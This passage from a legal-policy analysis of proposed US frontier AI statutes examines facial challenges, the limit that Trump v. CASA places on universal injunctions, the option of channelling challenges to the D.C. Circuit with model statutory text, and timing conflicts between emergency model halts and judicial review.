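### Facial challenges and the limit on injunctions

A developer would probably bring a facial challenge, attacking the whole statute, as soon as it became law. Most facial challenges are hard to win because *United States v. Salerno* (1987) requires the challenger to prove that the law has no valid application. A university with an unusual experiment could instead win an exemption that applies only to itself.

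Facial challenges are easier to win under the First Amendment, where a court can strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. Even so, in *Moody*, the social media case, the Supreme Court sent two facial challenges back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. A statute that applies mostly to tests of hacking and loss of control would be hard to strike down over a few disputed questions about biology. Claims that Congress lacked the power to pass a provision, or delegated too much authority, are more dangerous to a statute because they usually apply to every developer.

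In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the relief a successful challenger can obtain. Three district courts had barred the government from enforcing an executive order on birthright citizenship against anyone in the country. The Court held, 6 to 3, that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may not protect everyone else just because the policy seems unlawful.

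If one AI lab won an injunction, the others would therefore still have to obey the statute. This gives the statute only limited protection, because the few frontier labs can all afford to sue. The winner could release models without approval while its competitors waited, so they would have a strong reason to file within days. A trade association could also sue on behalf of all its members, and *CASA* left class actions available.

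The decision also left open whether courts may set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, as they have done for decades. Because that Act applies to agencies and not to Congress, a testing duty in the statute is safer from a nationwide ruling by a single district judge than the same duty in a regulation.

### One court and a deadline

Congress can avoid years of conflicting decisions by sending every challenge to one court. It did this in the TikTok law, which required challengers to file in the federal appeals court in Washington within 165 days. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, less than nine months after President Biden signed it. The horseracing law, by contrast, was still in dispute six years after it passed, with the appeals courts divided.

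An AI statute could provide:

> (a) Only the United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit may hear a claim, including a constitutional claim, that this Act or a rule under it is invalid. A developer may not raise the claim as a defense in a civil case if it could have raised it under this section. (b) A developer shall file within 90 days after the provision or rule first applies to it. The court shall decide within 120 days. (c) This section does not cover a developer's objection to a particular refusal, inspection or penalty.

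The mention of constitutional claims is necessary because in *Axon v. FTC* (2023) the Supreme Court let companies take such claims to ordinary district courts where the statutes did not clearly send them elsewhere. The sentence on defenses responds to *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), which held that a district judge may reject an agency's reading of a statute in a later lawsuit unless Congress has expressly said otherwise. The Court allowed a similar bar on late defenses, even in criminal cases, in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but that case involved a wartime law on price controls, so limiting the bar to civil cases is more cautious.

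Subsection (b) starts the time limit when the law first applies to a developer, so that a company founded in 2030 still gets a hearing. Subsection (c) is there because an appeals court does not hold jury trials and is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

Requiring all challenges to be heard in a single court has a serious disadvantage. Under *CASA*, a government loss in one district court exempts only the plaintiffs from the law, but a loss in the only court that can hear challenges would in practice exempt everyone. The requirement is probably still worth the risk, because if many courts could hear challenges, a developer that expected one of them to strike down the law would have little reason to build the testing systems it requires.

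### Where the repairs conflict

Precise wording helps a statute withstand delegation, vagueness and major questions challenges, but it becomes outdated and can limit the government's options. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's leaked draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. When a statute lists the grounds for blocking a model, a court will tend to assume that Congress meant to exclude all others.

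Leaving the details to an agency is not always faster. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The July FRONTIER Act sensibly defines a "critical safety incident" in the bill itself, and three of its four triggers do not require any harm. But one trigger is "loss of control," which the definition does not explain. A developer that has 72 hours to report, and could owe $1 million a day for failing to, should know whether an agent that ignores one instruction counts. Congress could write an interim definition and let the agency replace it.

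The SAFE AI Act has a related timing problem. The Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it would fall about fifteenfold over that period. The delay would give the agency time to take comments and write rules that survive in court, but until it ended the Secretary would have no official tests to justify a halt. A short list of tests in the statute, in force from the first day, would help with both problems. State laws would cover part of the gap, since the draft does not preempt them.

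Procedural safeguards create the sharpest conflict. A judge who applied the film licensing rules strictly might want a block on a model to end on a fixed date. The developer's framework that *Democratic Governance* examines sets such a date, so a company may release even a dangerous model if CAISI has not finished testing by then. Congress could reduce the conflict by making the agency's deadline strict for models that passed their tests and letting a judge extend it for models that failed one.

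Even safeguards that work separately may not fit together. The Director's emergency halt lasts 14 days. If the Secretary took 7 days to go to court and the judge took the 45 days allowed for reviewing a refusal, the ruling would come on day 52, and a dangerous model could be back in use for 38 days before then. Making the halt last 52 days would solve that, but it would let an official shut down a product for almost two months with no review. A better solution is a quick preliminary hearing:

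> The Secretary may ask a federal district court to extend a halt. If the Secretary files before the halt expires, it continues for up to 3 more days. The court may extend it for up to 14 days at a time if the Secretary shows that the model is likely to cause a danger named in section 5.

The Secretary could still act within minutes. A judge would see the evidence by day 17, and the government would have to justify the halt again every two weeks.
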